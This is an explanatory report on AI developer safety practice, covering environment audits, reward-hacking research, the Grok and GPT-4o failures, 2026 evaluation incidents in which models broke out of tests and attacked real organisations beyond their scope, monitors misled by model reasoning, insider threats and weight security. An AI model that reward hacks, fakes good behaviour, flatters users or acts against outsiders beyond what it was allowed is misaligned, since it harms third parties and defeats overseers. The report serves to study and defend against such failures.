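A company that can't review all its environments may inspect a random sample. If 1% of a large collection are defective, a sample of 100 has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing no defective environments, and so about a 63% chance of containing at least one. To raise that to 95%, the company would have to inspect 299.

| Share that is defective | Chance that a sample of 100 includes at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
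|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.01% | 1% | About 30,000 |

The top and bottom rows correspond to Anthropic's two errors. Redwood Research argues that an audit of 100 random samples of what the scoring program received would probably have revealed the larger error, if the auditor knew what to look for, but would almost certainly have missed the smaller one. The smaller error was concentrated near the end of training, when a fault may have more influence on the finished model, so Redwood Research suggests focusing some audits on that period.

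These probabilities assume that the inspector recognises every defect. If inspectors dismiss half of the real defects as false alarms, the 63% falls to 39%. Sampling also removes few defects. If 50 environments in a collection of 5,000 are defective, a sample of 100 will contain one of them on average, leaving the other 49 in place. A company can use sampling to learn that its review process isn't working, but to remove the defects it has to examine every environment, even if only with an automated check.

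### Training a model on 80 flawed environments

Anthropic has tested how much harm flawed environments do. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's own environments. For each environment, either a model had reward hacked it in a real training run or a quality review had found it hackable. The researchers then placed the trained model in simulated security tests, some based on real incidents from that summer. Another language model invented the result of every action, so no real system was at risk.

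The trained model broke out of its simulated test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it was allowed to use the internet but not to touch anything outside the exercise, and it attacked an outside system that it had described as real. In another, it found notes from an earlier AI agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset but stopped for ethical reasons, and it attacked the site anyway. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

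This is good evidence that training on hackable environments can produce such behaviour, but a before-and-after comparison can't by itself rule out that a lot of extra reinforcement learning of any kind would do the same. In an earlier experiment, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) also trained a model on real Anthropic environments. After learning to hack rewards, it began to cooperate with malicious actors and to fake good behaviour. Misbehaviour scores did not rise in a comparison run that penalised hacking, which suggests that the hacking, rather than the extra training, causes the misbehaviour.

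It is less certain that flawed environments caused the real incidents. Fortune (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic named their training environments as a source of the problem. But the researchers trained the experimental model on environments chosen for their flaws, whereas a released model trains on a mostly sound mixture, and nobody has published how the effect changes with the proportion of flawed environments. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in the simulations. The company believes its work in the spring prevented something worse, which is plausible but also the conclusion most favourable to it. Qi and colleagues call reward hacking "a plausible risk factor", and Anthropic says that it was not the only cause.

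The trained model behaved well when a test had no obvious scoring or offered no reward for misbehaving, a result that may matter more for change control. The researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research, and they warn that ordinary tests would hardly reveal a problem. In a later assessment of the incidents with its released models, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had also given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for such misbehaviour, including a security exercise that has no permitted solution. A company therefore can't skip the review of its environments and rely on tests of the finished model instead.

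A developer cannot expect review to catch everything either. Qi and colleagues consider reward hacking very hard to eliminate from large training runs, and expect this to get harder as models improve. They recommend deliberately trying to break environments, monitoring during training, and using inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the scoring is acceptable in that setting. This makes the model less likely to learn cheating as a general habit.

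### Two failures in live models

Changes to a live model can go wrong faster because they reach customers at once. Early on 14 May 2025, somebody at Elon Musk's company xAI changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that answers posts on the social network X. Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects. xAI said publicly that the change was unauthorised, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and bypassed the company's review process for prompts.

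xAI had a review rule, but one person could evade it. The company promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of the prompts on GitHub. Publication lets outsiders notice a bad change, but only if the published text is the one in use. A stronger safeguard would be for the live service to refuse any prompt that two people haven't approved, and to compare the hash of the prompt in use with the approved one every few minutes. As with LiteLLM's release rules, this works only if no single account can switch it off.

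A few weeks earlier, on 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, without any breach of the rules. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this reward had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Sculley and colleagues had warned about this kind of interaction ten years before.

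The update went through most of the steps in a good procedure. OpenAI ran automatic tests, which looked good, and tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial was unlikely to reveal the model's sycophancy, since people tend to enjoy flattery, and none of the release checks tested for it specifically. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable figures, and later called this the wrong decision. It then said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression.

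Such problems still occur. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that users of Anthropic's programming tool had complained for weeks before the company explained the cause. OpenAI reacted much faster, changing the system prompt to reduce the flattery two days after the release was complete. The next day it began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The bank could prepare the same two responses for its assistant. It could write and test a prompt that limits the assistant to simple questions, ready to use within minutes. One team could then fully restore the previous version while another looks for the cause.

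## Running safety tests with outside partners

Developers have other companies run some of their pre-release tests. Anthropic explained in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that outside partners offer more varied tests than it could build alone and assess its models independently. But when two companies share a test, each may assume that the other has checked a setting.

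Suppose a bank hires a security firm to attack its customer-service assistant. The bank assumes that the testers will use invented card numbers, and the testers assume that the bank has given them a copy of the assistant that can't freeze real cards. Neither checks, and on the first morning the tests freeze the cards of 300 customers. A company testing its own assistant could make the same mistake, but its engineers could look up both which card numbers the tests use and whether the assistant can freeze real cards.

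Tests of a model's hacking ability are especially risky. The developer asks the model to break into computers and turns off the safeguards that would normally stop it, to find out what the model can do without them. The test is then safe only if the model can't reach any real computers.

### Four break-ins from one partner's tests

Irregular, an Israeli security firm, builds such tests for several large AI developers. It has about 35 employees, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. Its tests for Anthropic included capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into an invented company's network and find a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Anthropic told the models they had no internet access. The models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two firms, and neither firm knew until late July 2026.

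| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside organisation's system, and nobody notices |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic later discloses in July |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the break-in at Hugging Face, which prompts Anthropic to review its own tests |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins the review, finds signs of internet access and stops all its cybersecurity tests |
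| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations, though it has trouble reaching one of them |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI that its models were involved in a similar incident |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| August | Anthropic finds transcripts that its review had missed, and the January incident among them |
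| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the fourth incident |

In the most damaging of the first three incidents, the invented target had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real site in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 outside targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded the target was real. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything.

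The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Until then, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random sample of 1,000 of these runs would have had about a 4% chance of including one of the six. Anthropic would have had to read about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance. An engineer could have found the open connection much more easily by trying to load an outside website from one of the test machines, because the connection was there whether or not the model used it.

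To publish the review quickly, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered this while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

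In the fourth incident, the model accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that another machine was using. The model tried to quit the exercise eight times, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, but a flaw in the test setup stopped it from quitting. It then got onto the internet, broke into an outside system and read one person's private information. The run ended only when the model used up its computing budget, SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports.

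### The dispute over the cause

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a model's tendency to behave as its developers intend. It also wrote to Congress that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". It later retreated from that letter, according to a list of criticisms quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. On 31 August, Anthropic named two further causes in the models' own behaviour. In September, it called them biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness (continuing to pursue a task even when this could do harm). Anthropic conceded that it had been wrong to make strong claims about what the models believed based only on their written reasoning.

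Experiments can partly separate the two explanations. If the models attacked real companies only because Anthropic had told them they were offline, correcting that belief should stop them. Anthropic restarted the models from partway through the original runs, changed the evidence they saw, and checked whether they still attacked.

Clearer signs that the network was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the original run, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real, so the outputs did contain evidence of this. A false belief that the system wasn't real therefore can't fully explain what Mythos 5 did.

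The results for Opus 4.7 better support the operational explanation. The model had identified its target as a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The research model's decision to stop looks less reassuring because it continued in most of the reruns. Anthropic has studied the January incident less closely. The model involved never described its surroundings as a simulation, and only 1% of its reasoning considered that the target might be an unrelated third party.

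OpenAI (2026) describes a hacking test, begun on 25 July, in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. AISI found 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in AISI's testing. The instructions may have contributed to this behaviour, because AISI had listed the networks that the models could attack but had not explained how they could use the internet.

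The January incident and the three from July appear to have required both an open network connection and harmful behaviour by the model, like the mixed cases in the regulator's files. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened on a sealed network. But an open connection rarely led to an attack, so the outcome also depended on the model. In Anthropic's simulated recreation of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The models said, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation, so these percentages may not carry over to real networks. Anthropic's later account is more convincing than its first because it rests on experiments and is less flattering to the company, but Anthropic was still examining its own products.

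### What Irregular and METR have said

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes most of the problems to internet access controls. The firm says it normally checks that an invented company name doesn't belong to a real company, but it missed a little-known site. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which can involve thousands of runs. In November, its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure and said the firm had fixed the fault the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw.

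In these accounts, neither Irregular nor Anthropic says who was responsible for confirming that the machines were offline. Irregular says that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, so the right setting may differ between tests. It now plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers, which suggests that the earlier arrangements were not entirely clear.

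The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* quotes several security specialists who found Irregular's account inadequate. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, pointed out that it includes no dates, no name of anyone responsible for the repairs and no way for outsiders to check whether the repairs work. He also found its explanations of the name clash inconsistent. Irregular blames an oversight, but says too that the site was obscure and that new sites can appear after a test is designed. Repeating the name check before each run would help if the clash came from a new site, but not if it came from a careless first check.

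METR could settle some of these questions. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. The first term was eight weeks and could be extended. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by early December. Its November report on how AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is separate, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes. The October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, is also separate. METR based that review only on the Risk Report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review.

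### A checklist for a shared test

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to follow a set of practices. The checklist below combines these practices with safeguards based on the four incidents. The costs are rough estimates.

| Check | Earlier assumption it would have exposed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written agreement on who verifies what | The other firm has made sure the machines are offline | A few hours for the first test, less once there is a template |
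| Connection test before each run | The network is set up as both firms intended | Seconds if automated, with no loss of realism |
| Confirmation that the task is solvable | The model can reach its target | Someone has to solve the task first, which may take days |
| Stated scope | The model can tell which systems belong to the exercise | Some realism, because real attackers ignore such limits |
| Live monitoring | A review afterwards will be soon enough | Computing time and false alarms |
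| Named person who can stop the run | A run that goes wrong will end by itself | Staff on call at night and at weekends |

The written agreement should name the person responsible for each setting and the evidence that person must produce. For example, Irregular's engineer could block outside traffic, and Anthropic's engineer could test the block from inside and record the result. Reading the first engineer's configuration file isn't enough, since both engineers might misunderstand it in the same way. If the test is meant to have internet access, the agreement should state that and the reason.

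A program can run the connection test by trying to contact several outside addresses from the machine the model will use. If any address responds, the run doesn't start. This test would probably have prevented all four incidents with very little effort, so a firm that has time for only one check should choose it. The program can also check whether anyone has registered the names of invented companies since the last run. Better still, the testers can use web addresses that end in ".test", which nobody can register because the ending is reserved for testing, although this may make it obvious to the model that the target is invented.

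A connection test detects open connections but not weaknesses in the barriers around the model, such as the unknown software flaw that OpenAI's models exploited on their way into Hugging Face. Anthropic therefore also asks partners to have the model look for ways out before the test begins, under close supervision and without internet access. This takes much longer than a connection test, so partners should do it before a series of tests rather than before each run. If the turnaround is 48 hours, there may not be time for it, and the developer should then extend the deadline.

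Whether a task can be solved matters for safety as well as test quality. In six of the seven runs behind the four incidents, the model had trouble reaching its intended target before it attacked a real one. Besides solving the task once beforehand, the testers need a program that checks every few minutes whether the target still responds, because the model in the January incident disabled its target during the run. They also need to give the model a command that lets it give up. If a test uses a problem that nobody has solved yet, the testers can at least confirm that the target is running and that the model can connect to it.

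Anthropic wants the scope written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. The claim "You do not have internet access" was false, and the models could take it as a reason to think a real system was simulated. An instruction still applies if the network is open. The scope should also cover tools and outside accounts, which AISI's instructions left unclear. The experiments suggest that this would have helped with Opus 4.7, but nobody should rely on it alone. In tests that recreated parts of the incidents, including one whose only solution was out of scope, Mythos 5 was the most willing model to act against outsiders.

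Each of the seven runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so there was time to step in. But a hacking test looks like an attack even when it goes well, and Irregular says that existing monitoring tools flag most of the legitimate activity in its tests. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can also be misled. When Anthropic tried its new after-the-fact monitors on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Watching the network is simpler in an offline test, since any traffic to an outside address other than the model's own service is a fault. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after its test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

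The person on call must be able to stop the run without waiting for the other firm's permission, and should tell that firm at once. Anthropic stopped its own tests on 23 July but did not notify Irregular until four days later, and in the meantime other developers could have been running tests with the same fault.

### What changed afterwards

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and resumed them once the new practices were in place. It also briefly paused its internal tests. It admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It added an escape monitor, similar to the one for its training environments, that ends the task and alerts a person. It also found misconfigurations in its own test environments that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. OpenAI said it would review how it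 agrees scope, internet access and stop conditions with its partners. In an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) found no evidence that any agent had hacked a third party.

These measures left open whether models should have internet access during tests. Anthropic reported on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during internal evaluations and everyday use, including sending a false tip to a police site. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Unlike the checks in the table, the suspension doesn't depend on anyone correctly judging which tests are safe to connect to the internet.

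The suspension makes some tests less realistic. Lahav and AISI argue that controlled internet access can be the best way to measure a model's hacking ability, because real attackers have it. A developer that never tests a model online may underestimate what the model can do after release. But many tests need only a small part of the internet. If a model needs to download tools, testers can put copies of common software packages on a server inside the sealed network. They can then keep live access for the few tests that can't work without it, and have someone watch those tests throughout.

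## Setting policies, access rights and incentives

An agreement about a shared test helps only if people still follow it when they are busy or behind schedule. Whether they do depends on how the company has written its rules, what each employee's account can access, and whether staff are penalised for slowing things down. Even a finished AI policy can fail, and in IBM's 2026 survey about two-thirds of the breached organisations didn't have one.

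### Testing one written rule

A policy can fail because it doesn't cover the AI system, it has no owner, its exceptions become routine, or managers set it aside to meet a deadline. Anyone with access to the records can check for all four failures by tracing how one written rule has been applied. Suppose the bank has had this rule since 2019: "Staff must obtain the security department's approval before sending customer data to outside software."

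| Failure | Test | What the bank finds |
|---|---|---|
| The rule doesn't cover the AI system | Describe three real uses of AI to two employees separately, and ask whether the rule applies | They disagree about a browser add-on that summarises emails |
| Nobody owns the rule | Send a real question to the person named as its owner, and wait two working days | The owner left in 2024 |
| Exceptions are routine | Count last quarter's requests, the exceptions granted, and the exceptions without an end date | 40 requests, 31 exceptions, 26 without an end date |
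| The rule yields to deadlines | Find three releases that needed approval, and compare the approval dates with the release dates | Two approvals came after the release |

The employees disagree because "software" in 2019 meant a program that the IT department installed, while the add-on arrived as a free browser feature. The bank could instead define the rule by what happens to the data, so that it covers any external service that can read customer data. The rule's new owner needs the authority to refuse requests, or they won't be able to enforce it.

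In its guidance on assessing the security of AI systems, Microsoft advises companies to document the reason for each exception to their data policies and get management's approval. The bank's 31 exceptions could mean that the rule is too strict or that the approvers don't read the requests. Rereading ten of the requests would probably show which. If nine were harmless and similar, the bank should allow that kind of request without individual approval, so that the approvers have more time for unusual ones.

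A rule may never have delayed a release because it never needed to, so the tester has to look for occasions when it should have. The tester should also compare the rule with its older versions. LiteLLM, for example, relaxed its release rule to publish more often, and a search for breaches of the new rule would have found nothing wrong.

### Least privilege, separation of duties and expiry

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access needed for the current task. Separation of duties means no one can carry out a sensitive action alone. Expiry means an exception ends on a set date unless someone renews it, so nobody has to remember to withdraw it.

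Giving fewer people access and requiring two people for sensitive actions can reduce risk a great deal. Suppose 500 employees can copy a valuable file, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of misusing that access or having their credentials stolen. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one such event in a year is 92%. With 20 employees, it is 9.5%. If copying the file takes two people, an attacker needs two of those 20 accounts, and the probability that at least two are misused or stolen in the same year is under 0.5%. Real accounts are less independent, as the theft of two engineers' tokens at LiteLLM showed.

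For training data, Microsoft recommends keeping research accounts out of production databases and production accounts out of research systems. It also recommends giving every dataset an owner and regularly auditing whether each account still needs its access. The bank's data scientists could work on a copy of the payment records with names and account numbers removed. Whoever prepares the labels should not be able to approve them for training. If a scientist needs the full records to investigate a fraud, the bank can grant access that expires after a week.

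Staff also use AI tools that nobody has approved. A bank clerk who pastes a customer's complaint into a free chatbot gives the provider data that the bank never agreed to share. If the bank only bans the chatbot, the clerk may just use it on their own phone, where the bank can't see it. It is better to offer an approved tool that does the same job and can open only the records the clerk could already open. A department shouldn't approve its own requests for tools. A team that needs a different tool could get a 30-day exception to use it with invented data only, after which the network blocks it again.

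Approved tools need limits too, because AI makes broad access more dangerous. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters investigation, reports that OpenAI kept most of its code in one large repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's complexity may once have deterred intruders, but an AI agent can search it quickly. In July 2026, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into several employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached some internal systems, including the repository. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main one doesn't contain its models' weights.

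### Insiders and model weights

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, examines how a developer could prevent this. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from leading AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. A summary of the same title by Irregular, a firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study, lists 38 distinct ways to attack and five levels of security. To deal with insiders, RAND recommends giving fewer people access to the weights and setting up insider-threat programmes, which typically combine vetting, monitoring for unusual access and a way for colleagues to report concerns.

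Least privilege suits model weights well. According to RAND, most uses of a model don't require free access to the whole file, so a researcher can send questions through an interface that returns only answers. Because the file is very large, limiting bandwidth also slows copying. If a model takes up two terabytes and its servers can send out only one megabyte per second, copying it would take 23 days. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) assumes that a typical leading developer has such bandwidth limits and requires several people to approve access to its most sensitive assets. It bases this assumption on companies' publications and staff presentations, not inspections.

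The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025, but RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two. In 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online after Meta had given it to approved researchers. Mistral blamed a 2024 leak on an employee of a customer with early access. Both leaks seem to have started with people the developer had chosen to trust.

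The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden backdoors in models, points out that insiders can poison training data without having to break in. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) adds that a company's unreleased models are both a target for insiders and a tool that increases the damage they can do. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes insiders who get remote IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures, and argues that ordinary background checks can't reliably stop those who work for states.

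No later work has replaced RAND's 2024 study, but two build on it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* develops requirements for the study's highest security level, which aims to stop the most capable states. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's method to the techniques and know-how behind the models. This knowledge is harder to protect than weights because an employee can pass it on in a conversation, often without meaning any harm. The experts consulted for the paper thought attackers of every level could readily exploit weaknesses in a company's staff and processes.

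Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which divides information so that few people know all of it. They consider the two lowest of their five security levels ordinary good practice. The third adds insider-threat programmes and formal classification of data, and the top two may require government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Measures at the top two levels severely hinder research, so a company has to decide which ideas need that much protection. It could reasonably protect its weights at level four and its ideas at level two.

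In January 2026, a federal jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology. According to the Justice Department's 2024 announcement of the charges, the engineer moved files to a personal account while secretly affiliated with AI companies in China.

### The recording device at OpenAI

A more recent case has not reached trial. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, according to Mint's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, though some reports say the 8th. The complaint alleges that the engineer was near the room about six times in September without authority to enter it. The room had no camera until OpenAI installed one, which allegedly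 recorded the engineer checking behind the television. OpenAI dismissed the engineer and said it had no sign of improper access to weights, source code or customer data.

On 6 November the engineer pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). On 24 November a judge granted him release on a $1 million bond. The defence says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for the Saudi government, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume their investigation was complete. A trial is expected in January, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

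Even if the court acquits the engineer, somebody left a recorder in a room meant for executives. A door that opened only for listed badges would have made that harder. A court filing also alleges that the engineer used an employee AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. If so, the tool answered questions that had little to do with an engineer's job. An internal assistant should check the user's access rights before it searches, and travel plans and meeting calendars should be restricted along with code.

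### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

Access rights also matter for business software. In early October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that it had entered the company's internal systems. After failing for several days to break into Anthropic's own software, Cathedral's researchers used AI agents to target the outside programs that Anthropic uses for sales and administration. The agents found a way in within 12 hours. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, the data they reached included meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

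Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not reached source code, weights or customers' conversations, and that Anthropic's monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic cut off the access the same day. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme (which pays outsiders for finding flaws) by not disclosing everything it had done.

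Cathedral replies that it followed industry practice and minimised its access to data, according to Inc. Russia's summary of Washington Post reporting. Each company has an interest in its version, since Cathedral sells security services to the US government and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, but described connections to outside software as a problem for the whole industry.

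The two accounts agree on the route of entry, which is enough to conclude that a company should manage each business program's access as it would an employee's, with an owner, a list of the records the program may read and a date on which that access expires. A program that schedules job interviews doesn't need to read the research team's messages. Anthropic switched off the affected services until their suppliers confirmed the repairs. A company can do that quickly only if it knows what else depends on those services.

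### Can good management prevent accidents?

Researchers who study accidents in aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight disagree about how much rules like these can achieve. In *Human Error* (1990) and later work, the psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes come from mistakes made at the time, others from decisions that managers made years earlier. On this view, serious incidents at AI developers will involve several weaknesses that had each seemed harmless.

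Reason's model also explains why layers of safeguards can protect less than expected. If three safeguards each miss one fault in ten and fail independently, only one fault in 1,000 gets past all of them. If a rushed deadline leads the same tired staff to skip all three, one fault in ten could get through. Anthropic's outside tests had relied largely on a single layer.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which killed seven astronauts in 1986. Hot gas had damaged the seals of the booster rockets on earlier flights, and each time the shuttle came back safely, NASA and its contractor came to accept that amount of damage as normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and stressed that most of the people involved believed they were following the rules. A similar drift at an AI company would appear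 in its records as warnings that staff kept reclassifying as acceptable. The reviewers at Anthropic who dismissed correct warnings about training environments may be an example, although a high rate of false alarms could also explain their dismissals. A team can guard against such drift by writing down, before a test, which result would stop the release.

Charles Perrow, also a sociologist, was more pessimistic. *Normal Accidents* (1984), prompted by the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argues that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, so a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Extra safeguards can make matters worse by adding complexity. The March attack on LiteLLM fits this point, because the attackers probably got in through Trivy,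 the security scanner LiteLLM used.

Perrow's theory fits some parts of AI development better than others. Anthropic could freeze its training environments for a month, so this part of its work is loosely coupled. Automated systems that install a new package within minutes of its release are tightly coupled, and a seven-day wait loosens that coupling. The theory best fits agents that act on live systems faster than a person can read their logs.

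The high-reliability school began with organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power, where people ran dangerous operations for years with remarkably few accidents. Staff reported small errors early, trained constantly, and let whoever knew most make urgent decisions regardless of rank. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can stop a landing. The theory predicts that an AI developer with the same habits could avoid most serious accidents. But carriers repeat similar operations thousands of times, while AI developers replace their models every few months and compete to release new ones first.

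In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared Perrow's theory with that of the high-reliability school, using near-accidents with US nuclear weapons, and found more support for Perrow's. Neither theory is easy to refute, because after an accident Perrow's supporters can blame complexity and the high-reliability school can say the organisation never had the right habits.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) applied these ideas to AI in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which treats organisational risk as one of four sources of catastrophe. They accept Perrow's view that accidents are hard to avoid, and note that engineers understand AI less well than they understand nuclear reactors. In one of their examples, OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed the sign of a training reward while tidying up code, and overnight the model learned to produce the most offensive text it could.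 Their remedies draw more on Reason and the high-reliability school, and include several independent layers of defence, separation of duties, internal audits and a culture in which staff question decisions. They argue mainly by analogy with other industries, though the incidents of 2026 have since strengthened their case.

Much of this advice is compatible. A developer can both slow the connections between its systems and reward early reports of errors. The disagreement matters in practice when the danger remains high despite good management. Perrow thought society should then give up the technology, and he held this view about nuclear power. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent is to stop training stronger models.

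### Anthropic's pause commitment and the cost of changing priorities

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that such promises made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. On this view, a careful developer that pauses alone lets less careful ones set the pace and can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry, and commits the company to regular public reports on risk.

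Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told Time that without fixed thresholds the danger could increase gradually, without any single moment setting off an alarm. Vaughan's concern is similar. Critics can also object that a pause commitment is meant precisely for when pausing is expensive, and that outsiders have less reason to trust a promise the company can withdraw when competition grows.

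The dispute depends largely on whether a lone pause would reduce the total risk. If rivals are weeks behind and wouldn't follow, it might achieve little. If a pause by a leading company would prompt regulators or rivals to act, Anthropic has given up something valuable. In August, Anthropic called for a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its pace, which is consistent with its reasons for the change but doesn't bind the company until others agree. By the deadline test, the commitment did yield to competition, although Anthropic changed it openly and explained why, which is better than quietly ignoring it.

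From early April that year, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Among other changes, Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

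If the 150 engineers spent three months on this, the work took 37.5 engineer-years. At an assumed $400,000 per engineer per year, that is $15 million, excluding the cost of delivering features late. A company that postpones such work may have to do it all at once and delay its products. Anthropic admits that the effort overlooked its evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where the July incidents then came to light. Even a company with a large budget therefore needs a complete inventory of what it should protect.

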